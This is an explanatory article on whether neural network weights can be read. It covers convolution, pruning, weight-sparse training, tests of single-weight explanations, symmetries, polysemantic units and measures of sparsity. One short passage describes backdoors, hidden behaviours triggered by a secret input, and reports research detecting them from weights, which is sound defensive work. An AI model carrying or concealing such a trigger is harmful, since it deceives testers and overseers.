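# Explainability of neural network weights: sparsity, modularity and readable features in convolutional networks

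## Weights, filters and the claim that they can be read

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the thing in it, through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. A training procedure adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are mostly right. The trained network often works very well, but its weights usually look like random numbers when printed out, which is a large part of why people call neural networks black boxes. Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside them. Some researchers in the field make the fairly strong claim that in certain networks, a person can tell what the weights are for by looking at them.

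### Neurons, layers and training

The basic part of a network is the neuron, which holds a single number. To compute that number, the network multiplies each incoming number x by its own weight w, adds up the products, adds one more learned number b (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function σ:

output = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A large input pushes the neuron's output up if its weight is positive and down if its weight is negative. The function σ has to be nonlinear, meaning that its graph is not a straight line. Otherwise adding layers would gain nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. One common choice is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which squeezes any total z into the range from 0 to 1. Another is the ReLU, which turns negative totals into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged.

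Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the one before. In a fully connected network, also called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), each neuron has a separate weight for every neuron in the previous layer, so even a small network has many weights. *But what is a Neural Network?*, from the mathematics site 3Blue1Brown, describes a small network that reads handwritten digits. It has 784 inputs (one per pixel of a 28×28 image), two hidden layers of 16 neurons each, and ten outputs, one per digit. That makes 784×16 + 16×16 + 16×10 = 12,960 weights and 42 biases, or 13,002 learned numbers in total.

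The digits come from MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten numerals, 60,000 of them for training. Most of the experiments on readable weights use MNIST because it is easy and quick. ImageNet is much harder. Its best-known version has more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories.

The standard training method is gradient descent. A loss function measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. The gradient gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The procedure moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats. *Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST*, a short demonstration from the software library scikit-learn, brings the loss down from 0.44 to 0.06 in eight passes through the training images, and the network then labels about 95% of new images correctly.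 The loss usually measures little besides errors on the labels, so weights that form a tidy pattern have no advantage over messy ones that classify equally well.

### Drawing the weights of one neuron

A neuron in the first hidden layer has 784 weights, one for each pixel, so readers can lay them out in the same 28×28 grid as the image. They can then colour the weights, for example red for positive and blue for negative, with stronger colours for larger values. The picture shows which pixels raise the neuron's output and which lower it. 3Blue1Brown reverses these colours and scikit-learn uses greys, so the legend is worth checking.

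Suppose a neuron has weights of +1 on five pixels in a horizontal row, −0.5 on the ten pixels directly above and below them, and zero elsewhere, with a bias of −3. A thin bright line along the row gives a total of 5 − 3 = 2, which the sigmoid turns into 0.88. A bright blob over all fifteen pixels gives 5 − 5 − 3 = −3, or about 0.05 after the sigmoid. The neuron therefore detects a short horizontal line at one place in the image, and a viewer could guess this from a picture of its weights, which would show a red stripe between two blue ones.

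The weights of trained networks are rarely easy to read. 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network* describes a small digit network that gets about 96% of new images right, yet its first-layer pictures look "almost random", with loose blobs instead of the edges one might have hoped for. This result may not generalise, because the network has only 16 neurons per hidden layer and, according to scikit-learn, longer training gives weights a much smoother appearance. Some of the randomness also comes from pixels that are black in every training image, such as those in the far corners of MNIST. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the brightness of its pixel, so the weights for these pixels keep their random starting values unless training includes a penalty that shrinks all weights.

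A fully connected network has no information about which pixels are neighbours. If the pixels of every image are shuffled in the same way, the network will learn the scrambled digits about as well as the originals. Because the architecture doesn't favour smooth strokes or edges, any that appear in the weights have to come from regularities in the data.

### Convolution

A convolutional layer does build in the idea of neighbours. Its weights sit in a small grid, the filter (many authors say kernel), which might be 5 pixels wide and 5 high. The layer places the filter over the top left corner of the image, multiplies each of the 25 weights by the pixel under it, adds up the products and writes down the total. Then it moves the filter one pixel along and does the same again, until it has covered the image. For position (i, j) the total is

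z(i, j) = b + Σₐ Σ_c w(a, c) · x(i + a, j + c)

where a and c run over the rows and columns of the filter. The important detail is that w does not depend on i or j: the same 25 weights serve everywhere. If they detect a short horizontal line, they detect it wherever it occurs.

The map of outputs from one filter is called a channel. A layer normally has many filters and so produces many channels. All the values in a channel come from the same weights, so it makes sense to treat the whole channel as one unit, like a single neuron in a fully connected layer. Inputs can also have channels. A colour photograph has three, for red, green and blue. A filter applied to it has a separate grid of weights for each channel and adds up the results, so a 5×5 filter has 75 weights.

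A pooling step, which has no weights, often sits between convolutional layers. It slides a window over each channel and outputs one number per window, usually the largest value or the average. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, point out that pooling makes the output less sensitive to small shifts of the image.

The receptive field of a value is the patch of input that can affect it. In the first layer this is the 5×5 window, and it grows in deeper layers. For example, if 2×2 pooling follows the first layer and the second layer also uses 5×5 filters, each value in the second layer depends on 5×5 pooled values. These cover 10×10 positions of the first layer, which depend on 14×14 pixels, a quarter of an MNIST image.

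This growth is one reason deeper weights are hard to read. A first-layer filter connects directly to pixels or colours, so a picture of it is meaningful by itself. A deeper filter may consist of dozens of small grids, one for each incoming channel, and a grid is hard to interpret without knowing what its channel responds to. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compare the task to reverse-engineering a compiled program, where the weights are the machine instructions and the reader still has to work out what the variables hold. They also note that researchers had rarely looked at weights beyond the first layer.

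### A convolutional layer as a constrained fully connected layer

A convolutional network is a special case of a fully connected one. *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions* (d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues, 2019) describes two restrictions that turn a fully connected network into a convolutional one. Locality sets every weight outside a small window to zero, and weight sharing forces all the windows to use the same values.

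Dumoulin and Visin write out a small case. Take a 4×4 image and a 3×3 filter, and unroll the image into a list of 16 numbers, row by row. The filter fits in four positions, so the layer is a matrix with four rows and 16 columns, and its first row reads

w₀₀ w₀₁ w₀₂ 0 w₁₀ w₁₁ w₁₂ 0 w₂₀ w₂₁ w₂₂ 0 0 0 0 0

The other three rows contain the same nine weights in shifted positions. Here 36 of the 64 entries are non-zero, so the matrix is hardly sparse. It is sparser for an image of realistic size. For a filter that moves one pixel at a time over an image without padding (extra zeros around the border), their rule gives i − k + 1 outputs along each side, where i is the width of the image and k the width of the filter. A 5×5 filter on a 28×28 image therefore gives 28 − 5 + 1 = 24 outputs along each side, or 24 × 24 = 576 in total.

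Written as a full matrix, the layer has 576 rows and 784 columns, or 451,584 entries. Each row has 25 non-zero weights, which gives 576 × 25 = 14,400 in all, or 3.2% of the matrix. These 14,400 weights take only 25 distinct values. The general formula for ordinary methods in *A Simple Sparse Matrix Vector Multiplication Approach to Padded Convolution* (Chaudhry, 2024) gives the same number of multiplications, 14,400. The table compares this layer with the two less constrained layers of the same size, leaving out biases. A locally connected layer has locality without weight sharing.

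| Layer from 784 pixels to 576 outputs | Entries that may be non-zero | Weights to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 451,584 | 451,584 |
| Locally connected | 14,400 | 14,400 |
| Convolutional | 14,400 | 25 |

The last column is attractive to a human reader because its twenty-five numbers fit in a thumbnail-sized picture. The number of zeros in this matrix carries no information about what the network has learned. The designer put them there before training began, and a convolutional layer with random weights has exactly as many as a trained one.

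The convolutional arrangement is one of the possible settings of a fully connected network, but d'Ascoli and colleagues found that training from ordinary random weights did not produce it. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and it reached about 72% accuracy on new images. A fully connected network with the same layer sizes, started from random weights, reached about 55%. They also measured how much of its weight lay outside the local windows, as a ratio of norms (the norm is the square root of the sum of squared weights), and got about 97%. Much of that is because there are far more weights outside the windows than inside, but gradient descent clearly did not drive the outside weights towards zero. When the researchers instead copied a convolutional network into fully connected form and let all the weights train freely,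 the ratio never went above 8%, which suggests that the starting point of training matters a great deal.

### Pruning

Training can also produce zeros. Pruning sets the least important weights of a trained network to zero, then usually trains the rest a little further to compensate. The simplest measure of importance is size. In the digit network above, pruning the smallest 90% of the 12,544 weights in the first layer would leave about 1,250, scattered wherever the larger ones were, whereas the zeros of a convolutional layer follow a pattern fixed in advance. Size is a crude guide, though, because a modest weight on a pixel that is often bright may affect the output a lot, while a large weight on a pixel that is always black has no effect.

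Other methods produce a similar result during training. One adds a penalty on the size of the weights to the loss, which *Seeing is Believing* (2023) lists alongside pruning as a common way to encourage sparsity. Another keeps only the largest weights in each matrix, and keeps fewer of them as training continues. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls this weight-sparse training. It has become the main setting for recent attempts to explain single weights, such as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026).

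### Why anyone wants to read weights

Most interpretability methods run a network on a collection of inputs and record its activations, the values its neurons take, so their findings depend on the inputs chosen. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason to analyse the weights of an image model directly, since a biased set of images can bias the explanation. A more worrying case is the backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A tester who does not know the trigger may never see the behaviour, however many inputs they try, even though the weights that produce it are always present in the network.

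In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) give perhaps the clearest demonstration on images of how much can be learned from a network's weights without running it. They used only the weights of digit classifiers to compute the patterns that counted most for each digit. In networks trained without safeguards against overfitting (fitting accidents of the training examples), some of these patterns concentrated on a few stray pixels near the edges of the useful area, so the overfitting was visible before anyone tested the network. They also worked on a puzzle in which a network sorts MNIST images by a secret rule. They recovered the rule from the weights and found that the answer is "true" if the image closely resembles one particular picture of a 1, or that picture's negative. However, the method needs a special layer, in which each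 neuron multiplies two weighted sums together and has no other nonlinearity. It did not work on the puzzle's original network, so Pearce and colleagues trained a network with this kind of layer on the same task.

The evidence is thinner for backdoors. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about the weights of other networks. On the easiest type of backdoor, it caught 94% of the tampered networks but wrongly flagged 20% of the clean ones. Those networks had only about 2,000 learned numbers each, and the language model may pick up statistical traces that mean nothing to a person.

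### The claim

Blazek and Lin (2020) state the claim that weights can be read most plainly in *A neural network model of perception and reasoning*. They present essence neural networks, which are built mainly by separating clusters of training examples instead of by gradient descent, and describe the weights as "explainable, sparse, and modular". This means that a person can see what the weights stand for, a few strong weights dominate, and the weights fall into groups that do separate jobs. They also report that the convolutional version learns "more explainable features", where a feature is whatever property of the input a unit responds to. The comparison is with a convolutional network trained by gradient descent, so it compares training methods. Finding out whether convolutional networks learn more explainable features than fully connected ones would take a different experiment that compares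 architectures.

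## What it means for a weight or a feature to be explainable

Blazek and Lin call both weights and features "explainable." Researchers use the word in at least four senses, and weights that are explainable in one sense may not be in the others.

### Four senses of the word

In the loosest sense, weights are explainable if a picture of them resembles something a viewer can recognize. The weights of the line detector from the previous section look like a short horizontal line, and a viewer can see this without running the network. But people easily see patterns, even in random blobs, and this method gives them no way to find out that they are wrong.

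An explanation meets a stricter standard if it predicts how a neuron will respond to new images. For example, someone can use the description "short horizontal line" to predict which images will make the neuron respond, then run the network and count the mistakes. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) mention evidence in their survey, *Toward Transparent AI*, that natural images that strongly excite a neuron can help people predict its responses better than artificial images optimised to excite it.

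A description can predict a neuron's responses and still be wrong about its role, because the rest of the network may not use the neuron's output. Intervening on the neuron tests its role. In an example from Räuker and colleagues, a neuron detects only dogs, so removing it should make the network worse at classifying dogs.

Weights can also count as explainable because someone built them for a stated purpose. For example, the tool Tracr translates a program written by a person into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that these weights are interpretable because of how Tracr constructs them, not because of training. This sense of explainability matters for essence neural networks, where a procedure creates a neuron to separate two clusters of examples. That purpose explains the neuron's weights even if nobody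 can recognise a pattern in them. The stated purpose still needs checking, since later layers may use the neuron for something else.

Weights and features are readable if a person can say what pattern they stand for. A description of a component is faithful if it matches what the component does in the network. Resemblance to a pattern can make weights readable, but showing that a description is faithful takes prediction or intervention.

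Researchers have not agreed on which of these tests an explanation has to pass. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, note that researchers who reverse-engineer networks do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Many instead rely on the working assumptions that a network's activations hold the variables of a computation, that successive layers combine these variables in structured circuits, and that the circuits carry out algorithms a person can at least partly understand. Simon and colleagues also list a formal definition of learned features among the open problems. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes defining a mechanistic explanation as a description of internal variables and causal pathways that is localised, built from parts, predictive on new examples and testable by intervention, without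 requiring that it resemble something familiar.

### Weights, features and single decisions

Explaining a feature means saying what a unit responds to. Researchers can do this without looking at any weights, by running the network on thousands of images and collecting the ones that activate the unit most. Explaining a weight means saying what one connection contributes to a unit's response. Suppose a unit that responds to car wheels receives input from an earlier unit that responds to curves. The explanation of the weight between them might be that a curve is evidence of a wheel. That explanation depends on accurate descriptions of both units, so a mistake about a feature also undermines the explanation of every weight attached to it.

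According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), researchers use the word "feature" for single neurons, for directions in a layer's activity (weighted combinations of many neurons) and for the components of circuits, because they disagree about the right level of analysis. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes how researchers first studied single units, then looked for other objects to study because what a network represents does not always correspond to individual neurons.

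Explaining a single decision is different from explaining a weight or a feature. If a network labels an image as a 7, attribution methods score each pixel for its share in that answer. In the simplest case, a single neuron without a nonlinearity, a pixel's share is its weight times its brightness. A pixel with a weight of 2 contributes 2 when it is white (brightness 1) and nothing when it is black (brightness 0). Because the share changes from image to image while the weight stays fixed, a heat map of the scores for one 7 may be a poor guide to the next. Räuker and colleagues leave attribution to inputs out of their survey of networks' inner workings. They also warn that gradient-based explanations are only as valid as the linear approximation behind them, which holds close to one input.

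### A test for single weights

In a July 2026 study of weight-sparse transformers, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim give single weights descriptions that can prove wrong. They call a weight interpretable if a short description can identify the inputs on which setting that weight to zero changes the model's predictions. Their models read text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one.

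For each weight, the researchers ran the model with and without it and recorded how much the prediction changed at every token. They passed the most affected stretches of text to a second language model, which wrote 100 candidate descriptions, each a short piece of Python code that returns true or false for any token. One weight, for example, received the description "the token is *import* or *from*", two common words in Python programs.

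Two checks score each description. The first, recovery, keeps the weight wherever the description answers yes and deletes it everywhere else:

recovery = 1 − (L_yes − L₀) / (L_del − L₀)

Here L₀ is the loss of the intact model, L_del is the loss with the weight deleted everywhere, and L_yes is the loss with the weight kept only at the "yes" tokens. The second check, called inverse, uses the same formula but replaces L_yes with the loss when the weight is kept only at the "no" tokens. A good description has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. Suppose deleting a weight raises the loss by 0.0004. If keeping it only at the "yes" tokens reduces the rise to 0.00004, recovery is 0.9. If keeping it only at the "no" tokens reduces the rise to 0.00036, inverse is 0.1. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, which is 0.9 in this example, and the pass mark is 0.75.

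A description that matches every token would get a perfect score without explaining anything, so the researchers reject any description that covers more than half of the tokens. This cap probably matters more than the second check. If a weight's effect at one token has little influence on other tokens, recovery and inverse must add up to about 1, as they do in the examples the paper prints. The second check then adds little to the first. With the cap, a description that picks tokens at random scores 0.5 at best.

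The researchers then rescored the chosen descriptions on text that had not been used to write them. In the strictest count, a weight passed only if its description passed on average over ten new slices of text and also scored clearly higher than a meaningless description. The table gives the share of sampled non-zero weights that passed.

| Model | Same text | One new slice | Ten new slices, strict |
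|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, trained on general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Training had forced about 98 to 99% of the weights in the two sparse models to zero. The fairest comparison is between the two story models, which have the same architecture, and there the sparse one did about six times as well. The first column shows why the new text was needed. Without it, even the dense models seem to have a fair number of interpretable weights, and most of these disappear under the strict count. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which is higher than the strict figures.)

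Most non-zero weights failed even in the sparse models. The pass rate was higher, at roughly a quarter, among weights whose deletion did the most damage. Dense models have very few such weights because they spread computation over many more connections, so part of their low score may come from effects too small to measure. The sparse models still have an advantage for explaining a network one weight at a time, because a weight with no measurable effect leaves little to explain.

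The same study shows the difference between explaining a feature and explaining a weight. One neuron in the code model responds mainly to numbers, so its feature is roughly "digits". The study describes each of the neuron's nine non-zero incoming weights separately, and several of the descriptions are of numbers of a particular length, such as one, two or three digits. The sparse story model has a neuron for speech verbs such as "said" and "whispered". Some of its weights respond to those verbs and others lower its activation on words like "thought" and "believed", a difference that the neuron's label does not show.

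Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that their test covers when a weight matters, not what it computes. The score also depends on what the descriptions are allowed to mention. One weight, which helps the code model decide whether to close a quotation, scored −0.98 when the descriptions could refer only to the current token and 0.83 when they could also refer to up to eight earlier ones. Changing the language model that writes the descriptions moved the pass rates by as much as 30 percentage points, although the ranking of the four models stayed the same. The pass rates are useful for comparing models, but they don't measure a fixed amount of interpretability in any one model.

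### Rotating the units

Someone can make readable weights unreadable without changing anything the network does. Take a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity, so that its output is y = W₂W₁x. A rotation matrix R has the property that RᵀR is the identity, because Rᵀ rotates everything back. Replacing W₁ by RW₁ and W₂ by W₂Rᵀ therefore gives

y = (W₂Rᵀ)(RW₁)x = W₂W₁x

which is the same function as before.

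Now let W₁ be the 2×2 identity matrix and W₂ = [1, 0]. The first hidden unit copies the input x₁, the second copies x₂, and the output is x₁. This is easy to read from the weights. If R is a rotation by 45 degrees, the hidden units become 0.71x₁ − 0.71x₂ and 0.71x₁ + 0.71x₂, and W₂ becomes [0.71, 0.71]. The output is (0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂) + (0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂), which is still x₁, but each hidden unit now mixes both inputs, and the three zeros among the original six weights are gone. The two versions give the same output for every input, so readability and sparsity are properties of the chosen weights, not of the function they compute.

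In layers without a nonlinearity, any invertible matrix can take the place of R, as long as the next layer undoes it (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022, *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*). ReLU units remove most of this freedom. With ReLUs on the hidden units and the input (1, 2), the original network still outputs 1. In the rotated network, the first unit's total is −0.71, which the ReLU turns into 0, and the second unit's is 2.12. The output is 0.71 × 2.12 = 1.5, so the rotation has changed the function.

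*Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) explains two changes to the weights that never alter a ReLU network's output. One is to reorder the units of a layer along with their weights. The other is to multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and divide its outgoing weights by c, which works because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). If the weights are displayed as images, reordering changes only the order of the images, and rescaling changes an image's brightness but not its pattern, so a readable pattern stays readable. However, rescaling makes comparisons of size between units unreliable. With c = 10, a unit's incoming weights look ten times as important, although the network behaves exactly as before.

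Other nonlinearities allow different changes. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) notes that with tanh, an S-shaped function centred on zero, a unit's incoming and outgoing weights can switch sign together, which swaps the red and blue in the picture. The sigmoid and GELU (a smooth relative of the ReLU) allow no rescaling.

Godfrey and colleagues tested the theory on a small convolutional network. They transformed one layer, froze it and everything before it, and trained the later layers further. The network lost much less accuracy after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation. They suggest that this may justify studying single units in ReLU networks, and their test with rotated units in larger image networks also supports this. The justification does not extend to layers without such a nonlinearity. It also does not mean that a description of a unit in one network applies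 to another network. Their experiments agree with earlier findings that two networks trained from different random starts differ in more than the order of their units.

### A filter that does nothing

A picture of a filter shows the weights coming into a unit, but the unit's effect also depends on its bias and on the weights going out. The line detector from earlier has weights of +1 on five pixels and −0.5 on ten others. Suppose it also has a ReLU and a bias of −6. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, so the highest possible total is 5 − 6 = −1, and the ReLU outputs 0 for every image. The bias doesn't change the picture of the weights, so a viewer would still call the unit a line detector and wrongly predict that it responds to lines.

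If all the outgoing weights of an edge filter are zero, the description "edge" can predict the channel's responses perfectly, and only an intervention reveals that the network makes no use of them. Grigsby and colleagues describe a less obvious case, in which two ReLU neurons in neighbouring layers are never active on the same input. A small change to the weight between them then has no effect, because on every input either the first neuron outputs zero or the second stays at zero. Training therefore need not give that weight a meaningful value. Experiments by Grigsby and colleagues on untrained networks suggest that networks are more likely to have weights that can change in this general way without effect as they get deeper, and less likely as the layers and the input get wider together.

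Räuker and colleagues list idle parts as a common hazard for anyone interpreting weights or neurons. Researchers can often prune most of a network's weights with little loss of performance, so many of the weights that someone might try to interpret hardly matter. The survey also distinguishes neurons that researchers can simply delete from redundant ones, whose function other weights could take over after some rearrangement. Redundancy makes interventions harder to interpret. If two channels contain the same edge filter and the next layer needs only one, deleting either one changes nothing, but deleting both might do a lot of damage. A filter may therefore help the network detect edges even if deleting it alone has no effect.

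### Units with several meanings

Some units, usually called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things. In the image classifier ResNet50, one unit responds strongly to both lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks, according to *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026). The label "lipstick" would be readable but only partly right, because the first unit also responds to boars. Polysemantic units also make interventions harder. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a polysemantic neuron mixes the causal pathways of all the concepts it encodes, so deleting it disturbs all of them.

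The best-known explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in a layer's activity and letting the directions overlap. Three features can share two neurons if their directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which lie 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching component of that feature's direction, adds the products and applies a ReLU. If only the first feature is present, the three sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU sets the two negative ones to zero, leaving the correct reading. If the first two features are present together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works well when features rarely occur together, but no neuron represents a single feature. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data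 Statistics to Feature Geometry*, caution that researchers have mostly studied superposition in idealised settings, where features are sparse and uncorrelated.

A unit can be polysemantic without superposition. The rotated network above has two inputs and two hidden units, enough for one unit per input, yet each unit responds to both inputs. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* quotes a glossary in which Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, writes that there may be a perfectly interpretable set of directions that doesn't line up with the neurons.

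The observer may also have missed what the examples have in common. The most famous polysemantic unit is in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* (2020), an essay by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, presented it as a mixture of unrelated concepts. In October 2026 Cammarata, now at the startup Goodfire, withdrew that reading in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cats' faces and car fronts share a pointed V shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the unit also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* describes a revision of the essay later that month, which says that the unit does still detect cats and cars, with the V shape as their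 common feature.

In a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata argues that polysemanticity is often "more a claim about the observer than the neuron". The essay attributes most of the remaining cases to what it calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to detect related patterns during training. One language neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Using modern AI tools, Cammarata estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. An earlier project had interpreted 1.7% of that model's neurons. Thezvi objects to treating such figures as a like-for-like improvement.

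"V shape" is a better description than "cats and cars" because it also applies to images nobody had in mind when they first labelled the unit, and because a snail's shell could have proved it wrong. Other new labels may be less informative. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Nanda thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. A broad enough phrase will cover almost any collection of images, just as a description that matches every token gets a perfect recovery score. Limiting how much a description may cover and counting its mistakes on new images would settle such cases.

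## How sparsity is measured

Blazek and Lin also describe their weights as sparse. Anyone with the weights can calculate their sparsity, whereas testing a description of a weight takes an experiment. However, researchers use several formulas for sparsity, and the same weights can be sparse under one and dense under another.

### Counting zeros

The strictest measure is the share of weights that are exactly zero. If L0 is the number of non-zero weights and n the number of all weights, then

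share of zeros = 1 − L0/n

Counting zeros works well for a pruned network, where the removed weights are exactly zero, but badly for weights straight from gradient descent, which are hardly ever exactly zero. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) objects that L0, the number of nonzero weights, treats a tiny value the same as a large one, so a little noise makes the measure unreliable. The usual fix is to count every weight with magnitude below a small threshold as zero, but the result then depends on the threshold. For the weights (3, 1, 0.1, 0.1), the share of zeros is 0% with a threshold of 0.05 and 50% with a threshold of 0.2.

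### Measuring concentration

Other measures compare the large weights with the small ones. They ignore signs, so −2 counts as 2.

The Hoyer measure uses two norms. L1 is the sum of the magnitudes, and L2 is the square root of the sum of squares.

Hoyer = (√n − L1/L2) / (√n − 1)

The ratio L1/L2 is 1 if only one weight is non-zero, which gives a score of 1 (sparsest), and √n if all n weights have the same size, which gives a score of 0. Hoyer used this score in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* to control how sparse the parts of an image model are.

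The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. The symbol w₍ₖ₎ denotes the k-th smallest weight magnitude.

Gini = 1 − 2 Σₖ (w₍ₖ₎/L1) · (n − k + ½)/n

The Gini index is 0 when all weights have the same size. Its maximum for n weights is 1 − 1/n (*Low Rank Optimization for Efficient Deep Learning*, 2023), so four weights can score at most 0.75.

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) is

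IPR = Σw⁴ / (Σw²)²

If k weights have the same size and the rest are zero, the inverse participation ratio (IPR) is 1/k, so 1 divided by the IPR is a rough count of the large weights. Physicists use the IPR to tell whether a quantum state is concentrated in one place or spread out. *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) applied it to the neurons of fully connected networks.

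For the weights (3, 1, 0, 0), the L1 norm is 4 and the L2 norm is √10, or 3.16, so the Hoyer measure is (2 − 1.26)/1 = 0.74. The Gini index is 1 − 2 × (¼ × 1.5/4 + ¾ × 0.5/4) = 0.625. The IPR is (81 + 1)/10² = 0.82. The table adds two other sets of weights.

| Weights | Share of zeros | Hoyer | Gini | IPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| (3, 1, 0, 0) | 50% | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
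| (3, 1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0% | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.82 |

The last row has no zeros, so by the share of zeros it is as dense as the first. Its IPR is the same as in the row above to two decimal places. The IPR uses fourth powers, to which small weights add very little, so it hardly changes when 0 becomes 0.1. The Gini index and the Hoyer measure change noticeably.

### Six tests for a measure

Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen measures of sparsity for six properties, most of which come from the study of inequality. The table gives an example of each property and shows which measures always satisfy it.

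| Property | Example | Sparsity should | Number of zeros | IPR | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood: take from a large weight, give to a small one | (0, 1, 3, 5) → (0, 2, 3, 4) | fall | no | no | yes | yes |
| Scaling: multiply every weight | (0, 1, 3, 5) → (0, 2, 6, 10) | stay | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Rising Tide: add the same amount to every weight | (1, 3, 5) → (1.5, 3.5, 5.5) | fall | no | yes | yes | yes |
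| Cloning: copy the whole set | (0, 1, 3, 5) → (0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5) | stay | no | no | no | yes |
| Bill Gates: make one weight enormous | (0, 1, 3, 5) → (0, 1, 3, 20) | rise | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Babies: add zeros | (0, 1, 3, 5) → (0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 5) | rise | yes | no | yes | yes |

Only the Gini index met all six requirements. Using the share of zeros instead of their number fixes the cloning failure but not the other three. The Hoyer measure fails only on cloning, which lowers its score in the example from 0.48 to 0.37. Hurley and Rickard consider the cloning requirement debatable, and it makes no difference when every set has the same number of weights.

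A measure's dependence on the number of weights matters when comparing architectures, because a 5×5 filter has 25 weights and a first-layer neuron in a fully connected digit network has 784. If all the weights are random draws from a Gaussian, the filter gets a Hoyer score of about 0.24 and the neuron about 0.21, a tolerable difference. Their IPRs are about 0.11 and 0.004, so the filter looks almost thirty times as concentrated only because it is smaller. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a relative of the Hoyer measure that passes all six tests. Its simplest version is 1 − L1/(√n · L2).

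The scaling test covers only scaling all the weights at once, but rescaling a single ReLU neuron also leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Suppose a layer has two neurons, each with incoming weights (1, 1). Pooled together, the four weights have a Hoyer score of 0. Rescaling the first neuron changes them to (10, 10, 1, 1) and raises the score to 0.45. Scoring each neuron separately and averaging the results avoids this problem.

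### Fat tails

Kurtosis measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from rare, extreme values. For n weights that average zero, it is n times the inverse participation ratio (IPR). A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. Distributions with more extreme values than a Gaussian are called fat-tailed. One example is the Laplace distribution, which also has a sharper peak and has a kurtosis of 6.

Ordinary training tends to produce weight distributions with fat tails. Fortuin, Ober and colleagues trained a fully connected and a convolutional network on MNIST by gradient descent, without any penalty on the weights (*Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, 2021). The weights of both networks had fatter tails than a Gaussian, and a Laplace distribution described the tails reasonably well. In a deeper convolutional network trained on colour photographs, the weights had somewhat fat tails in the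 early layers and were close to Gaussian in the later ones. Fortuin and colleagues suggest that each filter has a few large weights in one small region and near-zero weights elsewhere, which would produce fat tails. A layer's pooled weights would also have fat tails if some neurons had larger weights overall than others, even if each neuron's own weights were Gaussian.

The next table shows how such tails affect the scores. The first two rows give approximate values for 784 random weights. The last row is for the line detector from earlier, which has five weights of +1, ten of −0.5 and 769 zeros.

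| 784 weights | Share of zeros | Hoyer | Gini | IPR | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, Gaussian | 0% | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.004 | 3 |
| Random, Laplace | 0% | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.008 | 6 |
| Line detector | 98% | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.100 | 78 |

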